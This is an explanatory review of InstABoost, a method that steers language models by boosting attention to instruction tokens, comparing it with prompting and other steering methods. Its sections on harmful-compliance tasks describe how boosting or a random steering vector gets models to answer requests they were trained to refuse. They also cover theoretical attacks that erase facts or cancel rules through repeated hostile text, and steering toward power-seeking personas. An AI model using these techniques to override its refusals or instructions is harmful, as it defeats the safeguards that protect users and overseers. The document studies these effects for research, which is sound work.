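# InstABoost: steering language models by boosting attention to instruction tokens

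## What problem is InstABoost meant to solve?

InstABoost (Instruction Attention Boosting) is a method for making a large language model follow an instruction in its prompt more closely. While the model generates text, the method increases the attention weight on the instruction's words, at every layer and in every attention head, without changing the model's trained parameters. Vitoria Guardieiro, Adam Stein, Avishree Khare and Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania proposed it in June 2025. A revised version of their paper reports different results from the mid-2025 version.

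Developers control deployed models largely by writing instructions. A system prompt, the standing text that a developer puts ahead of a user's messages, may set a tone, rule out certain topics, protect private data or limit which software tools the model may use. The model is not guaranteed to follow these instructions. According to the later form of the InstABoost paper, *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*, they can fail when the context is long or when the user's text conflicts with them. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) point out in *Spotlight Your Instructions* that a user who wants to stress an instruction can do little beyond rewording or rearranging the prompt. Silva, Ayed and colleagues had already addressed much the same problem in *Pay Attention to What Matters* with GUIDE, a method that raises attention scores on instruction tokens.

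### How attention carries an instruction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then selects one, appends it and repeats. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model's layers revise in turn. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes this chain of revisions as a "residual stream" that each layer reads from and writes to.

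Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token position to another. A causal mask blocks every position from drawing on later ones. Jørgensen and Hansen illustrate this with two sentences, one about a bar that closes at four and one about a bar made of metal. At the word "bar", the model cannot tell the two meanings apart because the words that distinguish them come later. By contrast, every later token can draw on an instruction at the start of a prompt.

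The calculation in one attention head goes as follows. The model multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and so obtains three vectors, a query, a key and a value. (This "query" is a vector, and has nothing to do with the user's query, the question or request in the prompt.) To update one token, the head compares that token's query vector q with the key kⱼ of each position j up to and including its own:

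sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that length. A function named the softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Finally, the head sums the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, and the layer uses the result to update the token's hidden state. The usual shorthand for all tokens at once is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

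Suppose three positions have attention scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. Raising just one score increases that position's weight and lowers the other two, because the weights always sum to 1. Increasing the attention on one part of the prompt therefore reduces the attention on the rest.

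This lets us measure how much an instruction counts. The instruction span is the set of instruction tokens, which are placed before the user's query. The instruction share is the fraction of a token's attention, in one head, that falls on that span. If all scores were equal, a 20-token instruction in a 200-token prompt would have a share of 0.10, and another 800 tokens of conversation would reduce it to 0.02. Real scores are far from equal, and a head can concentrate on a few tokens in a very long text, but the example shows why length alone can weaken an instruction's influence.

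Each layer has many heads, each with its own matrices. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model used in the earlier version's experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 separate sets of attention weights for every token. In a model of this design, the instruction's tokens can affect the hidden states of later tokens only through attention.

### Two ways to steer without retraining

Steering a model means pushing its output towards a chosen behaviour, such as expressing an emotion, adopting a persona or answering more truthfully. Retraining can do this, but it takes computation and changes the model. Two other approaches take less computation and act only while the model generates text.

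Instruction-only prompting puts the instruction in the prompt and changes nothing inside the model. For anger, Guardieiro and colleagues told the model to answer a question as if it were feeling anger and to express the emotion clearly. This takes no training examples and works even when a company offers its model only through a web interface. Its weakness shows when the query pulls the other way. In the harmful-compliance tasks, which draw on the test sets AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the query is a request that the model's developers trained it to refuse, and the instruction tells the model to begin with "Sure," and answer regardless. In the earlier version, instruction-only prompting had an average steering success of 0.000 on these tasks. (Steering success is the share of test outputs that show the behaviour asked for.)

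Latent steering changes the hidden states directly. The experimenter collects positive examples, which show the behaviour, and negative examples, which do not. For each emotion, Guardieiro and colleagues took 500 sentences expressing it and 500 expressing other emotions from GoEmotions, a labelled collection of texts. The experimenter runs the model on these sentences, records its hidden states at one layer, and uses them to compute a vector v that represents the behaviour. During generation, the experimenter usually replaces a hidden state h with h + αv at one or more layers, where α sets the strength. The five latent baselines in the InstABoost paper differ in how they obtain v, and one also differs in how it uses v.

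| Method | Steering vector v | Operation on the hidden state h |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Mean difference between the hidden states of positive and negative examples | Add αv |
| Linear | Parameters of a linear classifier that separates positive from negative examples | Add αv |
| PCAct | First principal component (direction of greatest variation) of the positive examples' hidden states | Add αv |
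| PCDiff | First principal component of the differences between positive and negative examples | Add αv |
| Projection | Same vector as DiffMean | Remove the part of h that lies along v |
| Random (control) | A random vector, unrelated to the behaviour | Steer with it in place of a computed vector |

The random control matters because disturbing a hidden state can easily change the output. If a random vector changes the output as much as a computed one, the change is not evidence that the computed vector captured the behaviour. Latent steering also needs more preparation than prompting. It requires labelled examples, access to the model's internals, and a search for a layer and a strength, α, that work. Steering has no effect if α is too small and damages the text if α is too large.

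### The record of latent steering by early 2025

Studies from 2024 had already found problems with these methods. Brumley and colleagues tested two of the methods and found that success varied by task and that fluency suffered. Tan and colleagues found that some interventions had little effect and that the choice of dataset mattered more than the model's architecture.

The most direct comparison of steering with prompting is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025), which tested steering on 500 concepts and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from a public list of machine-written labels for features inside these models. A language model generated 144 short training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without it. The steered model then had to answer ordinary requests while working the concept into its response. A judge model scored each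 response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, how well it related to the request and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them, such as for ignoring the request, made the overall score zero.

On this scale of 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, DiffMean 0.239, the first principal component of the positive examples (PCAct in the table above) 0.105, and the linear classifier 0.098. Guardieiro and colleagues later used these three vector methods among their five baselines. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07, up from about 0.7 on the smaller one, while DiffMean hardly changed. ReFT-r1, the benchmark's own vector method, scored 0.543, much better than the older vector methods but still below prompting.

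The vectors did contain information about the concepts, despite their poor scores. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear classifier scored 0.940 and DiffMean 0.942. A direction that detects a concept very reliably may therefore be nearly useless for making a model produce it. Using a larger vector did not solve the problem, because it made the responses less relevant to the request for every steering method.

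AxBench's concepts are synthetic, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often describe particular tokens instead of broader ideas, so the benchmark differs from tasks such as steering a model towards honesty or away from toxic language. Both models it tests belong to one family. Jørgensen and Hansen add that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers trained the model to follow prompts. Their experiments use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many separate features, each of which can be used for steering. Sparse autoencoders had averaged only 0.165 in AxBench. With better feature labels and a strength chosen for each feature, they came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting remained ahead. These results change the ranking below first place and suggest that the weakness in 2025 was partly due to how researchers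 chose their vectors.

### Why strengthen the prompt from inside?

Guardieiro and colleagues wanted to compare the approaches on tasks closer to practical use. Their earlier version covers six types of task: emotion, persona, harmful compliance, toxicity reduction, truthfulness and general question answering. No approach performed best on all six.

Prompting was better at giving the model a persona that seeks power or wealth, with an average steering success of 0.860 against 0.585 for PCAct, the best latent method there. On the harmful-compliance tasks, the latent method Linear scored 0.662 and prompting scored 0.000. Neither approach helped much in question answering. The unsteered model and Linear both scored 0.590, and prompting scored 0.625, a difference well within the margin of error of about 0.07. Individual latent methods were also inconsistent across tasks. DiffMean, for example,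 averaged 0.527 on emotions and 0.015 on personas.

A random vector scored 0.825 on harmful compliance, higher than any of the five computed vectors, which complicates the case for latent steering on that task. It seems that almost any sufficiently strong vector can break refusal, so Linear's score of 0.662 is little evidence that its vector had captured compliance. DiffMean and PCDiff are closer to one baseline than two, since their averages are identical to three decimal places in every group of tasks. The two calculations may have yielded nearly the same direction.

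Neither prompting nor using steering vectors is a safe default for controlling a model. Prompting is unreliable where training opposes the instruction, and a steering vector that works for one behaviour may fail for another. InstABoost builds on prompting. The user still specifies the behaviour with an instruction, so there are no labelled examples to collect and no vector to compute. Because the instruction influences later tokens through attention, InstABoost boosts attention to the instruction to strengthen that influence.

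### Two versions of the paper

The June 2025 preprint compared InstABoost with instruction-only prompting and latent steering, and its evidence was almost entirely experimental. The revised version, titled *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, adds a theory in which the rules of an instruction compete with rules from the surrounding context. It also adds two earlier attention-steering methods, PASTA and SpotLight, as baselines, and rates outputs for relevance to the user's query as well as fluency. The 2026 ICLR listing gives the title as *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models*.

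The stated problem also changed between versions. The earlier version is mainly about finding a dependable steering method. The revised one opens with the danger that context overrides system prompts, refusal boundaries, privacy constraints and tool-use rules. However, its 15 steering tasks stay close to the original six types: six emotions, four persona tests, two harmful-compliance sets, and one task each for toxicity, truthfulness and general knowledge. None of them tests a privacy constraint or a tool-use rule. On the harmful-compliance tasks, the boosted instruction works against a refusal boundary, since success means that the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

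## How does the boost work, and why should it help?

InstABoost changes one step of the attention calculation. The user places the instruction before the query, and the model processes the prompt in the ordinary way until a head has computed its attention weights. The method then intervenes:

1. Multiply the weight on every instruction token by a fixed number, the multiplier M.
2. Divide all the weights by their new total, so that they sum to 1 again.
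3. Let the head combine the value vectors using the new weights, and continue.

The method applies the boost in every head of every layer, and again for each token the model generates. Generated tokens are not part of the instruction span, so the method never raises the weight on them. Setting M = 1 leaves attention unchanged. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) chose M from the range 1 to 20 for the experiments in the revised version of their paper, *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*.

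### Multiplying weights and adding to scores

The revised version writes the same operation as adding a bias B to each instruction token's score sⱼ before the softmax, leaving all other scores unchanged. Since exp(sⱼ + B) equals exp(B) · exp(sⱼ), this multiplies the token's term in the softmax by exp(B), and the softmax's division renormalises the weights. The two forms give identical weights when B = ln M, so M = 5 corresponds to a B of about 1.6 and M = 20 to about 3.0.

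If p is the instruction share before the boost, the share afterwards is

Mp / (Mp + 1 − p)

The boost multiplies the odds of attention going to the instruction rather than everything else by M. If the instruction's original share p is 0.10, the odds are 1 to 9. With M = 5 they become 5 to 9, a share of 0.36, and with M = 20 they become 20 to 9, a share of 0.69. The instruction's tokens keep their weights relative to one another. Every other token's weight is divided by 1 + (M − 1)p, which is 1.4 in this example at M = 5 and 2.9 at M = 20.

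The boost doesn't change how the model processes the instruction itself. Because the instruction comes first, the causal mask lets each of its tokens attend only to itself and earlier instruction tokens. The boost multiplies all of these attention weights by the same factor M, which cancels when the weights are renormalized.

That cancellation is exact only if no unboosted token comes before the instruction. Llama 3 prompts open with a start-of-text token, and it is unclear whether the boost covers it, because the revised version's formula numbers the instruction's positions from 0. This could matter because many heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever the text is about. Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the start token, 0.10 to the instruction and 0.40 to the rest. At M = 5, the instruction's share rises to 0.36 if only the instruction is boosted, but to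 0.15 if the start token is boosted too.

### How PASTA and SpotLight divide attention

Before InstABoost, GUIDE, from Silva and colleagues, had already applied an additive bias to tokens that the user encloses in tags. PASTA and SpotLight, the two attention-steering baselines in the paper's revised version, differ from InstABoost in which heads they change and by how much.

PASTA, from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), instead reduces attention to the tokens outside the highlighted text. It multiplies their weights by a small number α and then renormalises. This has the same effect as multiplying the highlighted tokens' weights by 1/α, but Zhang, Singh and colleagues chose it because it is more numerically stable. They fixed α at 0.01, which is equivalent to M = 100.

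PASTA applies this factor only in selected heads. To find them, Zhang and colleagues steered one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks, ranked the heads by the results, and kept those that ranked high on every task. On LLaMA-7B, the method worked best with 50 to 100 heads. Steering all the heads did worse than no steering on a task that required JSON output.

SpotLight, by contrast, acts on all heads and layers but sets the bias separately for each token and head. Venkateswaran and Contractor choose a target share T of attention for the instruction. If the instruction's actual share p is below T, SpotLight adds ln(T/p) to the instruction tokens' scores, so the multiplier is T/p and grows as p shrinks. Otherwise it does nothing.

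This rule undershoots its target. Multiplying the instruction's weights by T/p brings their sum to T, but the other weights still sum to 1 − p, so renormalising gives a share of

T / (1 + T − p)

The new share is below T whenever p is below T. Venkateswaran and Contractor derive the same result and prove that the new share lies between T/(1 + T) and T. It falls short of the target by less than 0.01 at their default target of 0.1, but by as much as 0.07 at a target of 0.3.

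The undershoot may also explain why they found that biasing the scores worked better than scaling the weights directly to match the target, especially at high targets. Scaling the weights and renormalising is equivalent to biasing the scores, so if both variants renormalise, they can differ only in strength, and the one that reaches its target exactly is stronger.

The table shows the effect of each rule on two heads, one that gives the instruction a tenth of its attention and one that gives it almost none. A target of 0.3 is the highest that Guardieiro and colleagues tried when tuning SpotLight.

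| Method and setting | Multiplier | A share of 0.10 becomes | A share of 0.001 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstABoost, M = 5 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.005 |
| InstABoost, M = 20 | 20 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| PASTA, α = 0.01, in a steered head | 100 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 3 or 300 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

InstABoost mostly strengthens heads that already attend to the instruction. A head that barely attends to it still largely does not at M = 20. Guardieiro and colleagues therefore argue that their method can skip PASTA's search for suitable heads. Zhang and colleagues failed when they steered all heads, which seems to count against this argument, but they used a factor of 100, five times InstABoost's maximum. Venkateswaran and Contractor also found, on Llama 3.1 8B, that steering every head in every layer worked better than steering a single layer or a single head.

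Guardieiro and colleagues also use the difference to explain why SpotLight's outputs drift from the user's question, arguing that enforcing a minimum share can leave too little attention for the rest of the prompt. The arithmetic only partly supports this explanation. Whenever SpotLight acts with a target of 0.3, it leaves at least 0.70 of a head's attention for everything else, whereas InstABoost at M = 20 leaves 0.31 in the head that started with 0.10 on the instruction. If SpotLight does leave too little attention for the question, this more likely happens in heads that normally give the instruction almost no attention, where SpotLight multiplies the instruction's weights by hundreds.

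### Instruction following as a contest between rules

Raising a language model's attention to an instruction does not necessarily make it obey. To connect the two, the revised version uses a model of rule-following from *Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with which it shares two authors, Khare and Wong. *Logicbreaks* represents instructions as rules of the form "if P and Q, then R".

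Xue and colleagues use an example from the video game Minecraft. A player can make wool from a sheep, string from wool, a stick from a log, and a fishing rod from string and a stick. If the player starts with a sheep and a log, the first round of applying every usable rule adds wool and a stick, the second adds string, and the third adds the fishing rod. Correct reasoning never loses a known fact, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and adds no fact without a rule to support it. Xue and colleagues prove that a sequence of steps has these three properties exactly when it matches this round-by-round procedure.

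They also prove that a transformer with one layer and one head can carry out the procedure, up to a maximum input length. Each fact is a number, 1 if known and 0 if not. Attention picks out the rules whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to the current facts, and the rest of the layer rounds the sums back to 0 or 1. Because the model adds where logic would use "or", an attacker who can insert a large negative number can erase a fact. The three attacks, one for each property, are erasing a known fact, cancelling a rule that should apply, and forcing in an unsupported fact.

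Guardieiro and colleagues divide the rules into instruction rules and competing rules, which come from everything else in the prompt and from the model's own earlier steps. At a given step, m instruction rules and k competing rules have their conditions met. The theory assumes that all of these have equal attention scores and that every other rule scores much lower. The boost then gives each applicable instruction rule a weight of M/D and each applicable competing rule a weight of 1/D, where

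D = mM + k

A rule's influence on a fact is its weight times a constant μ, which measures how strongly the model writes conclusions into its state. An ordinary competing rule adds μ/D to the fact it supports, and an instruction rule adds M times as much. A fact's sum rounds to 1 if it is at least 2/3 and to 0 if it is at most 1/3, with no guarantee in between. The formulas below omit the full theorems' small error term for attention to inapplicable rules.

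### How much harder is it to override an instruction?

Let κ be the size of the effect that an attacker writes into a competing rule, on a scale where an ordinary rule has an effect of 1. Erasing a known fact means pulling its value from 1 down to 1/3, so the attacker must subtract at least 2/3. The subtraction is κμ/D, which gives

κ ≥ (2/3) · D/μ

Forcing in a false fact means lifting its value from 0 to 2/3 and needs the same effort. Without the boost, D is m + k. The boost therefore raises the required effort by a factor of

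(mM + k) / (m + k)

With M = 5, four applicable instruction rules and 12 competing ones, the factor is 2.0. With 196 competing rules it is only 1.08, and raising M to 20 increases it only to 1.38. Guardieiro and colleagues describe overriding as "exponentially harder" under the boost. That is true of the growth with B when m and k are fixed, but the factor is below M whenever there are competing rules, and it approaches 1 as their number grows.

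Competing rules also accumulate even when the user adds none. The reasoner in *Logicbreaks* stores each past state as an extra row that always applies, so k rises by at least one with every step. The guarantee therefore weakens in long contexts and long outputs, although long contexts are one of the two problems that the revised version is meant to solve.

Cancelling an instruction rule is different, because the attacker has to outweigh a boosted contribution. The bound there is

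κ ≥ M − D/(3μ)

which rises almost in step with M as long as μ is large enough.

### When harmless context still counts

Not all competing rules are hostile. The user's question and the details in it also belong to this group, and a useful answer depends on them. Guardieiro and colleagues prove that the boosted model still applies every harmless rule correctly if, at every step,

μ/D ≥ 2/3

The condition requires a single ordinary competing rule to be strong enough to establish a new fact on its own. A larger M increases D, which makes the condition harder to satisfy. The condition does not apply when the user supplies only facts and no new rules, because every new fact then comes from the boosted instruction rules.

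The condition for harmless context to work limits the size of the attacks that the theory guarantees resistance to. The condition requires D/μ to be at most 3/2, and putting that limit into the bound for erasing or forcing a fact gives (2/3) · (3/2) = 1. So wherever the theory guarantees that harmless context works, it guarantees resistance only to attacks no larger than an ordinary rule. This makes sense because attention gives all competing rules the same weight, so if a helpful sentence can establish a fact, a harmful sentence of equal strength can too.

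Here are the numbers for m = 4, k = 12 and μ = 16:

| M | What one harmless rule adds to a fact (needs 0.67) | Effect needed to erase or force a fact | Effect needed to cancel an instruction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 4.33 |

At M = 5, an attacker needs twice the original effort to erase a fact, and a harmless rule has half its original influence. The last column is more favorable to InstABoost. Wherever the harmless-context condition holds, cancelling an instruction rule takes an effect of at least M − 0.5, so the boost protects the rule without shutting out the user's text. Cancelling an instruction rule is also the failure closest to a model ignoring its instruction.

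However, attackers can easily build up effort by repeating text. The effects of the repetitions add up in this model, so many ordinary-sized insertions can have the same effect as one large one.

Guardieiro and colleagues prove separately that, in SpotLight, a high enough target share prevents harmless rules from establishing new facts. The proof assumes that SpotLight reaches its target, which the rule as printed does not do when it acts. The proof still works if the target is replaced by the share actually reached, but it then applies equally to any method that produces the same share, including InstABoost with a large M.

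### A test on a small trained reasoner

The theorems concern a model with hand-chosen parameters. Xue and colleagues also trained small transformers on the same kind of logic puzzle, and found that the attacks for erasing facts and cancelling rules worked on them with minor changes. When they searched for attacks automatically, the successful ones reduced attention to the rule under attack. In the version with 64 possible facts, that rule's average attention weight was 0.29 without the attack and 0.16 with it. This is fairly direct evidence that attention determines which rules take effect, at least in these models.

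Guardieiro and colleagues applied InstABoost to such a trained reasoner and varied only B, from 0 to 2.5 (equivalently, M from 1 to about 12). They appended the hostile text once or several times and recorded how often it caused the intended error. With a larger B, the hostile text needed more repetitions to erase facts or cancel rules, as the theory predicts.

Forcing in false facts did not work reliably, even without the boost. Instead, repeating the attack made the model's answers nearly the same regardless of the original input. The experimenters therefore measured how much the answers varied between inputs, and found that this variation fell more slowly with the boost.

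On puzzles without hostile text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% at B = 0 to 99.3% at B = 2.5. Guardieiro and colleagues take this as support for their theorem on harmless context, but this may be a weak test. The puzzles in *Logicbreaks* consist of rules and some starting facts. If the boost covered all the rules, the clean puzzles contained no harmless competing rules for the boost to suppress, and the theory would predict almost no loss anyway.

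### What the idealised model leaves out

Real language models differ from the theory in ways that affect the size of the boost's effect, and perhaps its direction. The theory's most important assumption is that the instruction and the user's text get equal attention scores. In a trained head, a phrase in the user's text may score 3 points above the instruction, which gives it about 20 times the weight. A multiplier of 20 would then only make the two weights equal.

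The theory also requires B to be smaller than the gap between applicable and inapplicable rules. If a system prompt tells the model to refuse questions about bombs, for example, too large a boost could make this rule influence answers to questions about cooking. Nobody knows how wide that gap is in a model like Llama 3, or whether it is similar across attention heads.

The idealised reasoner also has only one layer, while Llama-3-8B has 32. A boost in the early layers changes the hidden states from which later layers compute their scores. The shares calculated above are for one head with fixed scores, so they do not show how the effect builds up through the network.

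Xue and colleagues make no definitive claims about large language models, but they offer some evidence connecting their theory to these models. Simple classifiers could recover the known facts from a language model's hidden states, and common automated attacks produced attention patterns like those in the theory. The attacks in the proofs use negative numbers that no ordinary rule contains, and Xue and colleagues assume that some real tokens can have the same effect.

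Guardieiro and colleagues consider if-then rules sufficient for the instructions they tested, and name richer kinds of rules as future work. An instruction such as "refuse if the user asks about bombs" fits the if-then form most clearly. "Respond as if you are feeling sad" fits much more loosely, because it has no condition to check and no single fact to establish. Six of the 15 tasks in the revised version are of this second kind.

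## Does it steer better than prompting and other methods?

InstABoost does better than instruction-only prompting at making models express emotions, and much better at making them answer requests they would normally refuse. It does slightly better on personas and about the same on question answering and toxicity. Its advantage over other steering methods is less consistent and depends on the model and the version of the paper.

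### What the 15 tasks measure

In six tasks, the model must answer ordinary questions while expressing one emotion: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. A text classifier scores only whether the output shows that emotion, not whether it answers the question.

The four persona tasks test whether the model can be steered into a power-seeking or a wealth-seeking persona. One question asks whether it would fabricate evidence against a corrupt politician to take his job. Each persona has a multiple-choice test, where success means choosing the power- or wealth-seeking option, and an open-ended test, where a judge model rates how strongly the answer shows the desire for power or wealth.

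On the two harmful-compliance tasks, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 classifies the output as harmful or not. The toxicity task uses sentence openings that previously led to toxic completions, and a completion succeeds if Perspective API, an automated rater, scores it below 0.5. A polite refusal can therefore count as a success, and in the paper's example both the prompted and the boosted model refuse. The two question-answering tasks are TruthfulQA, which offers a true answer and a plausible false one, and TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz.

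Most tasks have 50 or 100 test items. With 50 items, a success rate near 0.5 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14, so small differences between methods on a single task may be due to chance.

Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strength of the boost, M, separately for each task on validation examples. They kept the setting with the highest steering success among those with an average fluency score of at least 1 out of 2. The range of M starts at 1, which is plain prompting, so they could select no boost on a task where boosting hurts. This makes it hard for InstABoost to do much worse than prompting, so a tie between the two is weak evidence that boosting is harmless.

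### How much does it add to prompting?

The revised version reports these average success rates for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Task group | Test outputs | Instruction-only prompting | InstABoost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 200 | 0.860 | 0.925 | +0.065 |
| Emotion | 300 | 0.693 | 0.880 | +0.187 |
| Harmful compliance | 160 | 0.000 | 0.594 | +0.594 |
| Question answering | 200 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.000 |
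| Toxicity | 100 | 0.640 | 0.620 | −0.020 |

The gains on emotion and harmful compliance are far too large to be due to chance. The persona gain is 13 more successes in 200, which is just outside the margin of error.

The emotion gain comes from emotions that prompting handled badly. In the earlier version, the boost raised the fear score from 0.50 to 0.86 and the sadness score from 0.60 to 0.90. Prompting already scored 0.98 on disgust and 1.00 on surprise, so the boost could add almost nothing there.

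Prompting might also have done better with more effort, since the benchmark gives each task one plainly worded instruction. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) tests other attention-steering methods on newer models and finds that marking text with asterisks is a strong baseline for the Qwen3 family on a pronoun-changing task. Gemma3-4B responded less to the asterisks.

Emphatic wording has limits when instructions conflict, however. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory system and user instructions. In one set of simple prompts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction 6.6% of the time. Adding a sentence saying the model must always follow the constraint raised this to 10.8%. The same sentence raised the rate for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B from 4.9% to 31.7%, but the model still disobeyed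 most of the time. Better wording would probably narrow InstABoost's lead on some tasks without removing the need for a stronger method.

### Does it match or outperform every baseline?

The abstract of *Instruction Following by Principled Attention Boosting of Large Language Models* claims that InstABoost "matches or outperforms all baselines". The results on Llama-3-8B do not fully support this.

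SpotLight, which enforces a minimum share of attention on the instruction, averaged 0.927 on emotion, against 0.880 for InstABoost. With 300 outputs per method, that gap is about as large as the margin of error. On harmful compliance, the latent method Linear scored 0.662 against InstABoost's 0.594, a gap well within the margin of error. Both results could generously be counted as ties.

InstABoost's weaker result on joy is harder to explain away. In the revised version of the paper, the latent method DiffMean succeeded on 90% of the joy outputs and InstABoost on 66%, a difference of 12 outputs in 50. The earlier version described joy as the only task where InstABoost did worse than the best competing method.

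The evidence better supports the narrower claim that no other method did as well as InstABoost across all the groups. DiffMean scored 0.06 on surprise, where InstABoost scored 1.00. Linear averaged 0.270 on emotion in the earlier version of the paper. In the revised version, SpotLight made the model comply with only 4 of the 160 harmful requests, and PASTA, which steers selected attention heads, made it comply with none.

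PASTA may have been at a disadvantage, because the experimenters tuned InstABoost's strength for each task but kept PASTA at its recommended setting, α = 0.01, which may be too strong. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports that this setting made a model worse at IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, and that a weaker setting, α = 0.1, worked better. That rerun chose PASTA's heads from about ten examples, where the original used up to 1,000, so poor head selection may have contributed to the worse result.

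### Why a random vector can break refusals

In the earlier version, the random vector scored 0.825 on harmful compliance with Llama-3-8B, higher than InstABoost scored in either version. A random vector contains no information about the instruction, so a high score on this measure does not by itself show that a method made the model follow an instruction.

A strong disturbance easily breaks refusals, but that may not fully explain the score. The classifier judges whether a text is harmful, not whether it gives the user what they asked for, so it might count a confused passage on a dangerous subject as a success. On AdvBench, the random vector's average fluency score was 1.06, close to the lowest that the tuning allowed.

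The emotion tasks don't have this problem. The random vector scored 0.033 there, no better than the unsteered model's 0.043, so InstABoost's gain on emotion must come from something more specific than disturbing the model. On harmful compliance, some indirect evidence suggests that the instruction matters. PASTA and SpotLight also alter attention, and they left nearly all of Llama-3-8B's refusals intact, but they alter it by different amounts and in different heads than InstABoost does. A more direct control would be to boost an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the model still refused, that would show that InstABoost's effect depends on the instruction's content.

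### Results on gemma and Qwen

The revised version repeats the benchmark on gemma-7b-it, a Google model. Averaging its per-task results gives the following:

| Task group | Instruction-only prompting | Linear | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.545 | 0.600 |
| Emotion | 0.887 | 0.177 | 0.963 | 0.930 | 0.990 |
| Harmful compliance | 0.075 | 0.556 | 0.156 | 0.069 | 0.669 |
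| Question answering | 0.425 | 0.405 | 0.425 | 0.410 | 0.430 |
| Toxicity | 0.590 | 0.350 | 0.560 | 0.600 | 0.540 |

InstABoost has the highest average in four of the five groups, though its lead in question answering comes from a single TriviaQA question. TruthfulQA shows no difference between methods on this model, because the unsteered model and every steered one scored 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. Perhaps gemma's answers follow a pattern that none of the methods affects, such as favouring one letter.

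InstABoost's persona average combines very different results for two instructions that differ by only one word. On the open-ended wealth test, InstABoost scored 0.84 and prompting scored 0.38. On the open-ended power test, InstABoost scored 0.34, slightly below prompting at 0.36 and well below Linear and PASTA at 0.58 each. A boost that works for one instruction therefore may not work for a very similar one.

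Only the earlier version covers Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On that model, the boost raised open-ended power-seeking from 0.54 to 0.98, wealth-seeking from 0.68 to 0.96, and harmful compliance from 0.10 to 0.79. It matched prompting on toxicity and question answering.

Latent steering did very badly on Qwen, but the experimenters may not have tuned it well. On AdvBench, Linear scored 0.05 with a fluency score of 1.98, and both Projection and the random vector scored 0.00 with perfect fluency. These vectors seem to have been too weak to change much. The tuning rule would have allowed stronger ones, and on Llama-3-8B Linear had reached 0.80 with a fluency of 1.53. Other vectors were too strong. DiffMean's fluency on JailbreakBench was 0.08, so the text was close to gibberish. InstABoost's wide lead over latent methods on Qwen is therefore probably exaggerated.

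### Changes and errors in the results

InstABoost's average on harmful compliance with Llama-3-8B fell from 0.781 in the earlier version to 0.594 in the revised one. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.64 on AdvBench and from 0.67 to 0.52 on JailbreakBench. InstABoost scored higher than all five computed vectors on this group in the earlier version, but it scores lower than Linear in the revised one.

The reason for the drop is unclear. The latent methods' scores are almost identical in the two versions, so the test requests and the classifier probably stayed the same. InstABoost's fluency score rose from about 1.7 to 1.85 on both sets, which would fit a weaker boost, but a change in the code could also explain it. The other averages barely moved:

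| Task group, Llama-3-8B | InstABoost, earlier version | InstABoost, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Emotion | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Harmful compliance | 0.781 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.605 | 0.625 |
| Toxicity | 0.610 | 0.620 |

The earlier version is also inconsistent with itself. Its text gives InstABoost's success on AdvBench as 89%, while its detailed table has 0.85.

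A more serious error affects two latent baselines in its table of averages. The PCAct row appears to contain PCDiff's results, and the PCDiff row repeats DiffMean's. On emotion, for example, PCAct's six scores average 0.040 and PCDiff's average 0.050, but the table gives PCAct 0.050 and PCDiff 0.527, which is DiffMean's average. The same pattern holds in the other groups.

The persona group shows that this cannot be a rounding problem. The table gives PCAct an average of 0.585, but PCAct scored 0.04 and 0.10 on the two open-ended tests, so even perfect scores on both multiple-choice tests would bring its average to only 0.535. The 0.585 almost certainly belongs to PCDiff, which makes PCDiff the best latent method on personas. DiffMean and PCDiff look identical in the table but behaved very differently. These errors change which latent methods look useful, but not InstABoost's scores.

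The multiple-choice persona scores also appear to be counted in two ways. The per-task tables seem to subtract a point for each invalid answer, while the averages count only successes. On Qwen, for example, Linear scores −1.00 on the wealth test, which is impossible for a share of successes. Averaging the per-task persona scores for Llama-3-8B gives 0.885 for InstABoost and 0.795 for prompting, instead of the reported averages of 0.925 and 0.860. InstABoost scores higher than prompting with either method.

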